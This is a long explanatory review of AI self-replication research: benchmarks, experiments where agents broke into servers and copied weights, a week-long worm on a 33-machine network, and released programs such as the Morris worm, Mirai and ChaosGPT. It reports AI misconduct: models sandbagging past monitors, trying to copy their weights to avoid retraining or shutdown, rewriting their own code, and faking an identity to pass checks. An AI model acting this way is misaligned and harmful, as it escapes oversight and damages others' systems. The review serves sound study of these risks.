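| GPT-5 | 2 | 32.52 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 7.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 7.58 |

The overall score is a poor guide to ability. Each task's score multiplies success by speed, stealth and other factors, with points taken off for using too many resources, and a failed task can get up to half credit for partial progress. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five task scores, so one bad result lowers it sharply. For example, four tasks at 60 and one at 1 have an ordinary average of 48 but a geometric mean of 26. This is how Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every task but still came last, which Raizada and colleagues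 attribute to two tasks on which it was slow and went far over budget.

It is also odd that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each failed three of the tasks, since both program well and the tasks are elementary. The failures seem more likely to come from refusals, the deliberately indirect wording of the prompts or the tight resource limits than from a lack of skill.

SOCK's tasks also fall short of self-replication. Some accept a harmless program in place of a copy of the agent. The last one requires the agent to put its code in the other container and report its location, but not to start it. The agent copies its code but not the weights of the model behind it, and the test doesn't cover getting money or computing power. Grading the two abilities separately makes it easy to see that the only task involving another container requires no persistence. A model could therefore reach level 2 on both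 scales without making a copy that lasts on another machine.

### From the parts to the whole

The AI Security Institute designed RepliBench to measure and track the ability to replicate, but low scores can also be evidence that a model lacks it. If the benchmark's list of abilities is right, a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself. The institute doesn't claim that a model that can do them all would be able to replicate, and Air and colleagues criticise RepliBench for never testing the abilities together in one sequence.

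Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success at each of five steps. If the steps are independent and it gets one try at each, its chance of completing them all is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. With three tries at each step, the chance rises to about 72%. The agent's overall chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether it can recover from its mistakes. It can try again if software fails to install, but a clumsy break-in may alert the computer's owner and end the attempt.

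Real steps are not independent either. A small early error, such as choosing a machine with too little storage, may only cause trouble much later. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. They expect small models to overcome this by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate.

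The harness, the software built around a model, also affects the results. When the AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving a leading model's harness, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A model might therefore fail a test only because nobody has yet built the right harness for it, and a determined builder could spend much longer than two weeks on one.

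Simulated services are also easier to deal with than real ones, because a simulated cloud provider has no fraud department and nobody in a sealed network questions a higher bill. Saxton reports that the researchers who ran the Anthropic experiments call the results of that test an upper bound, because they left one way into each device without a password.

More realistic tests carry their own risks. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The challenge did not involve replication, but a realistic replication test that went wrong in the same way could leave copies behind. Uuk and colleagues reviewed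 19 studies of replication and other dangerous properties, and gave none a high rating for how closely its conditions matched real use. They suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to reach that standard for the most dangerous abilities.

Low scores may also become harder to trust. In experiments that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, OpenAI found that it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. An AI that put copying itself above everything else might have a reason to do this unprompted, since a high score could lead people to restrict it.

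None of these tests measures whether a model would try to copy itself unprompted. The AI Security Institute's trends report defines self-replication as copying without an explicit prompt, but RepliBench tells the agents what to do. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute accepts that even a perfect RepliBench score would not show that a model would try to replicate of its own accord.

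Other researchers test models' inclinations directly. PropensityBench puts models in 5,874 scenarios, some of them about self-proliferation, and records whether they choose dangerous tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the benchmark found alarming signs that models are willing to use them. A more capable model can be less inclined to misbehave. Astra is far better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks.

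## Experiments in which an AI copied itself from start to finish

Since December 2024, four research groups have tested whether agents can complete the whole copying process in a single run, rather than only its parts, as RepliBench did. The reported success rates range from zero to 90%, but they are hard to compare because the groups gave their agents very different amounts of help and did not all ask them to copy the same thing.

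### Copying with access already granted

The first claim of full success came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) built agents from two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the machine it was already using, without telling it how. Each agent started in a folder that held its own harness and weights, and it could send commands to the operating system and read the results. A trial counted as a success if a second model server and a second agent program were running at the end, independently of the originals.

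The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five of ten, and neither model refused in any trial. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98% for Qwen and from 24% to 76% for Llama.

Some of the failures were basic. In three trials the Llama agent did not know how to replicate. For example, it failed to recognise that a working copy needs its own model server, and in some cases it started a dummy server in place of the model. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that two programs were competing for the same network port, so it shut down its own model server, which ended its run. Its failure to check first suggests that it was not trying to preserve itself.

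Starting a second instance on the same machine is a much weaker result than spreading to another machine. Pan and colleagues first used two machines on a local network, and saw an agent copy a compressed version of itself from one to the other. For safety, they then moved the work to a single isolated server with eight graphics processors, enough to run two full copies at once.

They also tried two variations, and both models succeeded at each at least once. In the first, they told the agent to copy itself and then tell the copy to copy itself. Their wording didn't have the copy pass the order on, so the chain would have ended with the grandchild. In the second, they wrote code that detected when someone was shutting the agent down and immediately instructed the agent to replicate. The agent did, and its copy kept running after the original was shut down. A builder could use this method to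 make an agent harder to stop, but the resistance to shutdown came from the added code, not the model.

The same group extended the test to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, published in March 2025. Each model again had ten trials, but the target machine now had only basic software, so the agent had to find out what was missing and install it. Eleven models could copy themselves. Larger models did better, with success rising from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. No model that averaged below 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, could do so.

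A 10% success rate, or one success in ten trials, is enough to show that a model of this size can sometimes copy itself, which was the group's question. It would be too low for a builder who wanted a lasting line of copies.

OpenAI and Google had judged stronger models than these to pose little risk of replication. Pan and colleagues think the difference lies partly in their harness, which made the model plan three steps ahead and state what it still lacked. The task was probably easier too, since the agent already had its own files and access to the target. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, the agents copied their weights and harness and adjusted their plans after errors, but fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation. METR's definition includes making money and turning it into computing power, which these agents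 did not do. This objection is correct and narrows the claim, but it remains true that by the end of 2024, moderately capable open-weight models could set up a running copy of themselves once someone had given them a place to put it.

### Agents that carried their weights to new machines

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research removed that help in May 2026. Their agents had to break into each target before copying anything to it. Each target ran a web application with one deliberate flaw and no defences, and the prompt included the target's address. For the Qwen models, the researchers split the job between two agents. The first broke in and then started the second, which moved the weights and installed them.

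| Model | Runs | Refusals | Attempts | Working copies | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The published success rates leave out refusals, which makes sense if the question is what a model can do. But a refusal stops a chain of copies just as a failed attempt does. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate from 19% to 7% for the largest model and from 33% to 27% for the smallest.

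The largest model took full control of the target in 30 of its 47 attempts, but the second agent went on to find the model files in only 12 of those. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the break-in to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of room for text, and think a better harness would help. The newer Qwen3.6-35B succeeded, while its predecessor of the same size had failed every time, so size is not the only factor.

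In the study, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose in nine months from 6% with Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from the runs mentioned earlier, in which a closed model installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead of its own. In the same test, OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

A breakdown of the Claude runs shows where the improvement came from.

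| Attempts that got this far | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not refuse | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Took full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Copied the Qwen weights across | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Started the model server | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Left a copy that answered | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Opus 4 could already take over this target every time, so none of the rise is due to better hacking. Later models got better at moving very large files and getting unfamiliar software to run. Developers train models for this kind of work anyway, so they would have trouble leaving these skills out to keep a model from learning to replicate.

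The 81% success rate is also a poor guide to what would happen next. An Opus 4.6 agent that succeeded would leave behind a Qwen agent, and Qwen3.5-122B succeeded on the same target in only 19% of its attempts, so the second generation would be much worse at copying than the first. Air and colleagues reasonably present the Claude and GPT results as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

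### Whether the copies could copy themselves

To test later generations, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had succeeded and launched many new runs from it, against a target with a different flaw. They then repeated the process for a third generation. The success rate fell from 19% in the first generation to 9% in the second and 6% in the third. If an agent had one try at each step, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand times (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06).

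Second-generation agents took control of their targets in 107 of 114 runs, but they started the agent that does the installing in only 57 and left a working copy in only 10. The copies had the same weights as the original, so they were no less capable. The new targets may have been harder to install on, or the earlier agents may have left the machines in a state that was awkward to work with.

In most of these runs, the researchers' software started the agent on each new machine. When the agent had to start its successor itself, Qwen3.5-122B left a working copy in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

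The most complete demonstration used four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the new agent. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue. If each step had the 33% success rate that this model had in the main tests, all three would succeed in about 4% of tries. The chain shows that such a sequence is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often one would happen.

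Each machine in the chain had been set up in advance with a suitable processor, enough storage and a known flaw. O'Reilly, whose comments to the Guardian appear in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, objected that Palisade had used easy targets. Air and colleagues mostly concede this. They say that real systems have layers of defence that theirs lacked, and that real web applications rarely expose login details the way theirs did. They also say that the main obstacle outside the laboratory is likely to be finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors, a step they did not test.

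File size is another weak point. Moving 119 gigabytes in the 30 to 60 minutes that a replication took would require at least a quarter of a gigabit a second, which someone watching the network could notice. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and that the median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion. But that median covers all kinds of intrusions, and presumably few involve moving so much data. The better answer is that the most successful Qwen model was also the smallest. It needs less storage than the 122-billion-parameter model and runs on one data-centre processor instead of two.

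### A worm on a network of 33 machines

Air and colleagues measured short chains of copies on machines set up one at a time. In June 2026 Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and other institutions, put an agent on a simulated company network, told it to take over as many machines as possible, and let it spread for a week. They repeated this 15 times. The network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and household-type devices, and the agent started with no information about any of them.

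On average, the agents took full control of 23.1 machines and left running copies on 20.4 of them. They reached about five generations on average, and two runs reached the maximum of seven. The researchers used separate checks to confirm that the copies were there, because the agents sometimes rewrote their own code and their logs could not be relied on.

Only 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In most failures, the model correctly identified the flaw but then made errors in the code it wrote. The population did better than any one agent because when one copy failed to take over a machine, another later tried something different. The number of copies grew at a roughly constant rate at first, then more slowly as only the difficult machines remained.

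Three extra machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The agents received the public notices about these flaws during the run and took full control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. This supports the idea that such a worm would be less brittle than a conventional one. Network owners would also have less time to fix new flaws.

The worm mainly copied its harness. Only 5 of the 33 machines were supposed to have a graphics processor able to run the model, and the other 28 were meant to send their queries to copies on machines that did. In the main runs, the weights were not installed even on those five. Guan and colleagues had 30 graphics processors for all their simulated networks, so every agent used the same pool, and the model was available throughout. They acknowledge that this may make the spread look faster than it would have been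 for a worm that started with one suitable machine.

Guan and colleagues tested the missing step separately, on machines with real graphics processors. The agents installed the model, got it running and launched a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts, or about 69%. The researchers have therefore shown that an agent can spread through a varied network, and that it can set up its own model on a new host. Their conclusion that the worm sustains itself on stolen computing power is a reasonable inference from these two results, but no single run demonstrated it.

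Code written by Guan and colleagues also did much of the copying. The model often made mistakes when installing software on unfamiliar machines by itself, so they wrote tools that packed up the agent's code, installed what it needed and launched it. With these tools, 88% of the machines that the agents took over ended up with a running copy. The model dealt with whatever went wrong. Fixed code in the harness also made the agents cooperate by having each one reserve a target before attacking it and share any passwords it found. Without this, copies with separate aims might have competed for the same machines.

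O'Reilly's complaint about Palisade also applies to this network. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had software that looked for intruders. Guan and colleagues call this density of flaws artificial and say they did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many well-protected ones. But they also limited the worm by deliberately leaving out features that would have made it harder to detect or remove, and by using a 2025 model that fits on one processor.

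### Television boxes and a borrowed model

In experiments at Anthropic, published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman tested whether an AI could spread without any data-centre hardware. They focused on getting a model to run on unfamiliar devices. According to IT-Administrator's *Billighardware als KI-Brutstätte*, they largely left out breaking into devices because earlier work had shown that small models could do it.

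Their results come from separate tests that are easy to confuse. One used the 15 television boxes described earlier, which cost about $55 each. Each box held two layers of Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters. This showed that cheap devices can together run a fairly capable model. The model did not copy itself onto the boxes or from them to anything else.

Anthropic estimates that at the boxes' speed of 0.39 tokens a second, Gemma 4 would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a model on a new device, or roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that conventional malware can start running on a new machine within seconds, as long as the machine is what the malware's author expected.

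The spreading test used different equipment, eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The agent was directed by GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters and a file of over a terabyte. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. The machines could be entered without a password, so the result is an upper bound, although IT-Administrator notes in the researchers' defence that Mirai, a large botnet of household devices, also used a very simple way in, manufacturers' default passwords.

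GLM-5.2 was far too large for the machines it was spreading to, so it ran on a separate server throughout. On each machine it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about one-ninetieth its size. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it, according to Tom's Hardware. The smaller models could send requests for help to a larger one, but they sent no useful ones.

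This is the main reason to doubt that the experiments showed an AI copying itself. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026), Bailey calls "self-replicating" a misnomer and objects that gaining access was trivial. The Fudan group made much the same distinction in 2025, when they argued that installing an open-source model is less serious than self-replication because the installed model cannot replicate by itself. By that standard, the four groups' results are mixed.

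| Experiment | How the agent reached the machine | What it put there | Could the result make more copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | It was already there | Its own weights and harness | Yes, when told to |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen agents | Broke in | Its own weights, harness and prompt | Yes, in some runs |
| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT agents | Broke in | Qwen's weights and a harness | Only as a Qwen agent |
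| Guan and colleagues, main runs | Broke in | Its own harness | Yes, while the shared model was available |
| Zhou and Freeman, network test | Through an unlocked entrance | A smaller model | Only with GLM-5.2 still directing |

Bailey's objection is right about the last row and also applies to the third. It doesn't apply to the Qwen agents, which copied their own weights to a new machine and started a copy there that could do the same.

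In Anthropic's tests, the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B copies rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, without any change to their weights, when each generation passed notes about its failed attempts to the next. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no measurable difference, because the small models often sent it the wrong questions.

### Anthropic's forecast

The models that completed Anthropic's spreading test are too large for cheap devices, and those small enough to fit still make too many mistakes. The forecast mentioned earlier is that models of up to 30 billion parameters will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. It extends a trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, and Zhou and Freeman regard it as a rough estimate.

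The prediction does not appear to have come true by early December 2026, a few weeks before its deadline. Nobody seems to have reported a model of that size passing Anthropic's spreading test, and in November La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) still described the danger as theoretical. Bonifacic cites a later date from Canal, summer 2027.

Even if the forecast comes true, a small model might match GLM-5.2's score for general ability and still fail to install software on an unfamiliar device, since the index does not measure that directly. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after". A more capable model of the same size would still produce well under one token a second on those television boxes, although it might need fewer tokens to finish the job.

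The forecast was partly out of date when Anthropic published it. Five months earlier, Air and colleagues' Qwen3.6-27B, which is below the 30-billion limit, had copied itself across four machines. The two findings are compatible because Qwen had a data-centre processor on every host, a standard operating system and a harness that could divide the work between two agents. Small models can therefore already replicate on powerful, badly protected servers. It is not yet known when they will do so reliably on the cheap devices that people own in far greater numbers.

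The warnings around the study went well beyond its results. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that within a year AI might take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) describes the October study as apparently the first attempt to explain how this might happen, and adds that the experiments did not demonstrate replication through commercial data centres. Experiments on eight emulated devices with no passwords are very weak evidence for a claim about the whole internet. The researchers were more careful, and NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

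### Copying on instruction

In all the main tests, the agents copied themselves or another model because the researchers had assigned them that task. The results are evidence that the agents were able to do it, but they don't show that any of the models had copying as a goal of its own, let alone one that would persist if its instructions changed.

The refusals in Air and colleagues' study show that Qwen3.5-122B did not put copying itself first. It refused in 62% of first-generation runs, none of the second-generation runs and 78% of third-generation runs. The weights were identical, so the differences must come from the wording, the targets or whatever else had changed around the model.

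The closest thing to an exception is another scenario in the Fudan group's 2025 study. An agent working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and in some trials it copied itself without being told to. The group interprets this as the agent trying to survive so that it could finish its long-term goal. On that interpretation, copying was an instrumental goal, and an agent with nothing left to finish would have had no reason to copy itself.

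Air and colleagues cite a stronger case from 2024, in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would soon be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without those documents. Here too, the model had something to protect other than the number of its copies. Air and colleagues add that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose steeply.

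However, a builder may not need a model with a lasting goal. Guan and colleagues' worm kept spreading for seven days, and much of its persistence came from the harness, the ordinary code around the model. The harness took the agent through eight phases, from looking for machines to launching a copy, and checked that each phase had succeeded before starting the next. If the model kept repeating a failed approach, the harness made it try another. If it ran out of steps on a difficult machine, the harness sent it back to look for a new one. The model had only a small, immediate problem to solve at each point, and the code gave it no opportunity to drift into a different task.

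This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty of training a goal into the weights, at least for an agent that does nothing except spread. It is also easier to undo, because the goal is in files that a person can read and change. But the agents tend to rewrite their own code, so a copy could alter or damage the part that keeps it copying. Guan and colleagues saw agents edit their code when trying to get past a failed attempt or a security control, but did not set out to test whether the loop would survive many generations of such edits.

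## Self-copying programs and agents that people have released

People who release a self-copying program onto a real network have much less control over it than researchers who test replication in a laboratory, where they choose the machines and can switch everything off. The best-documented release is also one of the earliest, and it involved no AI.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris began writing his worm in October 1988, when he was a first-year computer science graduate student at Cornell University. According to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that ruled on his case in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he aimed to show how weak the security of computer networks was. He wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention, so he designed it to use little computing time and to be hard for other programmers to find or remove.

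Several copies of the worm on one machine would slow the machine down and reveal the worm. Each worm therefore checked whether a machine was already infected, and installed itself only if it wasn't. But someone could protect a machine by programming it to falsely report an infection. To get around this, Morris had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported that it was already infected.

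He expected the worm to make few repeat visits to the same machine. He also expected people to shut down most machines every week or two, which would wipe out any surplus copies. On 2 November he released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. Repeat visits were far more frequent than he had guessed.

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) lists what administrators recorded that night. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts to infect it in seven and a half hours. If every seventh attempt had added a copy, the machine would have gained about 32. The extra copies also searched for machines to infect, which led to more attempts and more copies. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting for the processor on one machine reached 100 within about an hour, compared with a normal figure below 10. Princeton's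 main computer crashed.

The rule that Morris added to keep people from stopping the worm thus led them to notice it within hours. Ignoring a machine's report of an existing copy only one time in seven slowed the surplus copying but didn't limit the number of copies. A cap of three per machine would have limited it, but people could then have kept the worm out by faking three copies. People can get around any limit that depends on what the host reports in the same way, so a builder has to trade some restraint for survival or some survival for restraint, and an agent told to copy itself at all costs would give up the restraint.

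Spafford's reading of the code differs slightly from the court's account. According to him, one worm in seven, chosen at random, never checked for other worms. When two worms found each other, the one due to quit spent a while guessing passwords before it stopped. The check for other worms could fail on a heavily loaded machine, so overcrowding made further overcrowding more likely.

The worm had no mechanism for halting its spread, as Spafford notes, so Morris could not call it back. When he saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message took well over 24 hours to get through. By then administrators had found their own remedies, and most machines were back on the network by 8 November.

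Nobody knows how many machines the worm reached. The often-repeated figure of 6,000 seems to have begun as a guess that it had infected a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected. Spafford puts the share at less than 5%, which would be under 3,000. An accurate count was probably never possible, because the worm deleted its files from the disk and restarting a machine removed the rest. The worm contained code to signal a computer at Berkeley after about one infection in 15, which might have provided a tally, but the code was faulty and no signal arrived.

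Dealing with the worm cost each site an estimated $200 to more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause damage. The Second Circuit held that they only had to prove he meant to enter the computers without authorisation. On that reading, someone who builds a worm cannot escape conviction by showing that it made more copies than planned.

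### Copying for money and attack power

Morris seems to have gained nothing from his worm. The people behind the largest self-spreading programs since then have mostly wanted something to sell.

Mirai appeared in the summer of 2016 and took over household devices such as cameras, video recorders and routers, hundreds of thousands of them at its peak. Three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, built it and pleaded guilty in 2017. They used the botnet to flood chosen websites with traffic, rented it to others and extorted protection money from hosting companies. Krebs on Security's *‘Satori’ IoT Botnet Operator Pleads Guilty* (2019) describes a 620-gigabit-per-second attack that took the site offline for almost four days.

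Mirai needed its builders' servers to copy itself. An infected camera searched for other vulnerable devices and reported them to the servers, which installed Mirai on them. This left the builders in charge, and an infected camera with no server to report to could not spread Mirai further.

Jha published Mirai's code in the autumn of 2016, and other people built on it. One group used it to make Satori, which infected up to 700,000 systems at various times. The group regularly renamed and improved Satori, and aimed it at internet providers, gaming platforms and web hosts.

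Kimwolf, which grew very large in 2025 and 2026, is also a variant of Mirai, according to Clubic's *Kimwolf*. It ran on Android television boxes, digital photo frames, webcams and similar devices. US prosecutors allege that Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, helped develop and run it and sold access to other criminals. Canadian police arrested him in May 2026. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) reports that prosecutors tie the botnet to record attacks of nearly 30 terabits a second, almost 50 times the size of the one on Krebs's site. Some victims lost more than a million dollars.

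The size of Kimwolf is nearly as uncertain as that of the Morris worm. Prosecutors put it at more than a million devices, while Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* gives more than 1.8 million. According to teiss' *Canadian national charged in alleged operation of KimWolf DDoS botnet*, the security firm Synthient found nearly two million infected systems, which used about 12 million different internet addresses a week, so counting addresses would have overstated the number of copies about sixfold.

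Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that several newer botnets had copied Kimwolf's successful way of spreading and were competing for the same devices. Botnets last in large part because people keep rewriting them. The authorities seized Kimwolf's servers in March, but a newer version had been running since February, according to *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026).

### Why builders treat copying as a means

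Customers who rent a botnet pay for the traffic it can send, so each copy adds to the capacity for sale only if it responds to commands. A program that put copying first would occupy the same devices but might not respond to a command to attack, or to stop attacking when the customer's money ran out. Its builder would take on most of the same legal risk with little to sell. A criminal business also has reason to limit the number of copies, because a larger botnet attracts more attention from police and rivals.

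People without malicious aims have also used self-copying programs as a means to an end. According to Spafford, researchers at Xerox PARC experimented some years before the Morris worm with worms designed to do useful work on many computers at once.

A recent design extends this idea to servers that pay their own way. Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, describe a fleet that shares freely licensed videos. Each server rents its own machine with Bitcoin and, when it has enough, rents another and sets up a child there. It follows fixed rules and involves no AI. Every 12 hours it checks its finances, and it may reproduce only if it would still have at least

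60(1 + c) days

of rent left afterwards, where c is an inherited "caution" between 0.35 and 0.9. The default of 0.5 requires 90 days. The child receives 40% of the Bitcoin that remains once the parent has paid the costs.

This is a much better limit than Morris's, because a server can check its own funds without trusting anyone else's answer. In simulations, €10,000 in starting funds produced a fleet of 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With income added, 40 to 80 servers were running over 510 days, during which 268 were created and 190 shut down.

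The limit did not hold steady, though, because caution changed slightly from parent to child and the less cautious lines reproduced faster when income was high. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected the cautious lines to survive better when income paused, but they didn't, so selection favoured servers with less of the built-in restraint. The design kept caution from falling below 0.35, and without that floor it might have fallen further. Every server also checks a shared code store once a minute and installs any update it finds, which gives the designers a simple form of control.

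Someone who made self-copying the top objective would have to want something other than income or useful work. The motive could be curiosity, art, ideology or vandalism, and some of these are easy to find among people who build AI agents.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, an anonymous person created ChaosGPT by giving five goals to Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's models in a loop. The goals were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The description of the last goal mentioned continued existence and replication, so ChaosGPT was an early example of a language-model agent whose stated aims included copying.

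The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons and made a note about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb. It tried to enlist a second agent, which declined to help. It also posted threats on Twitter until the company suspended the account. It does not appear to have tried to copy itself, and it had no access to its own weights.

ChaosGPT shows that such a goal is easy to state, but stating it achieved little with the models of the time. It is weak evidence about current agents, which are far more capable. Its goals were also very broad, and copying was only one of the five that the agent had to pursue. An agent that can search the web but can't identify a more useful next step will tend to keep searching.

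### Spore.fun

In December 2024, the Phala Network team launched Spore.fun, a project in which reproduction marked an agent's success. Each agent was a language model with a memory, a wallet and an account on X (formerly Twitter). When created, it issued its own "meme coin", a cryptocurrency with no use beyond speculation, and then promoted it. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could have offspring. An agent that fell short within a set period, such as 14 days, was supposed to delete itself.

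Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the project for several months. They were not part of the team but relied partly on interviews with the developers and data the developers shared. They counted two offspring in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025 all 13 had stopped running, and only the original agent remained, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

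The agents therefore reproduced on the open internet and, for a while, paid for their own computing, but people supplied nearly everything that made this possible. A fixed piece of code created the child when a coin passed the threshold, so the model did not have to decide to reproduce or work out how. The money came from human speculators during a meme-coin craze.

People also threatened the agents. Traders and their automated programs watched for new coins and bought up the first supply, which wiped out one early generation. The developers wrote patches to protect later generations, but they could also shut down any agent with a kill switch. X could limit or suspend the accounts the agents depended on for publicity. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need so much help are evolving in the wild or in a dangerous sort of terrarium.

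Two of the agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical settings but accumulated different memories. About two weeks later, a developer proposed that their offspring include features suggested by the public. Adam posted that it wanted no such features in its offspring, while Eve welcomed them. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' memories and to chance in the model's output, and see no sign of conscious intent. The difference is still a problem for anyone who wants an aim to stay the same across generations, because within a month these two copies had given opposite answers about how to reproduce.

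### Automaton and other agents that must pay their way

Conway Research's *automaton*, released in 2026, removed the coin threshold and relied on the agent to earn the money it needs to run. The project page describes an agent that improves and copies itself with no human operator, and adds that "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An automaton pays for its machine and its model from its own wallet. In principle, one that earned more than it spent could use the surplus to fund a copy of itself.

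There is no independent evidence of any such success. The blogger vmxd, in *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*, examined the code of an unnamed project whose description matches Automaton's. The blogger thought the software was well made, including the part that lets a parent agent manage its children. However, a user who had run it for 14 days reported that it completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on inference and earned nothing. Most of its work seems to have been unsolicited sales proposals, which reached at least "live proposal batch #265".

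That is a second-hand account of one run, and other accounts are no more reliable. In *Surviving as an AI Agent* (Tiphis), an agent called Fortune Cat describes running for more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud, the service that hosts automatons, and paying for its own computing. It isn't clear how much of that money the agent had earned itself.

*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post on the blog of another survival agent, samiopenlife, is more specific, though nobody has verified it. The agent had a budget of $30 a day and found one paying customer, in its second week. The $50 it earned would have covered less than two days, so someone else paid for the rest.

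*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) gives a more optimistic account of the mechanics, arguing that the necessary services already exist because an agent can receive money in a cryptocurrency wallet and spend it on inference and servers. It cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is roughly $29 a day, slightly less than samiopenlife's budget, so it would have left nothing to fund a child agent.

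The argument about services is probably right, but it covers only how an agent spends money, which is easier than earning it. As vmxd points out, a wallet lets an agent spend but doesn't find it customers. A more capable agent might find some. An agent with fewer scruples might also find other sources of money, and the pressure to survive could push it to use them. In Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive*, a blogger told agents in a simulator to earn money by any means necessary. One with a small computing budget kept reminding itself to stay within the law and earned nothing. Another, with a budget 100 times as large, invented a name, address and work history to get past a job site's checks. With so few runs, the difference could be chance.

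The project's creator, who uses the name Sigil, reports buying more servers for Conway Cloud to make room for automatons. An agent that rents space there depends on Sigil's hardware as well as its user's money, so it is less independent than the word "sovereign" suggests.

### Agents made of a few text files

Spore.fun's agents reproduced without copying a model. Agents built on OpenClaw, a newer, free framework that became very popular in early 2026, could do the same by copying even less. Only a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and the rest of the software is public.

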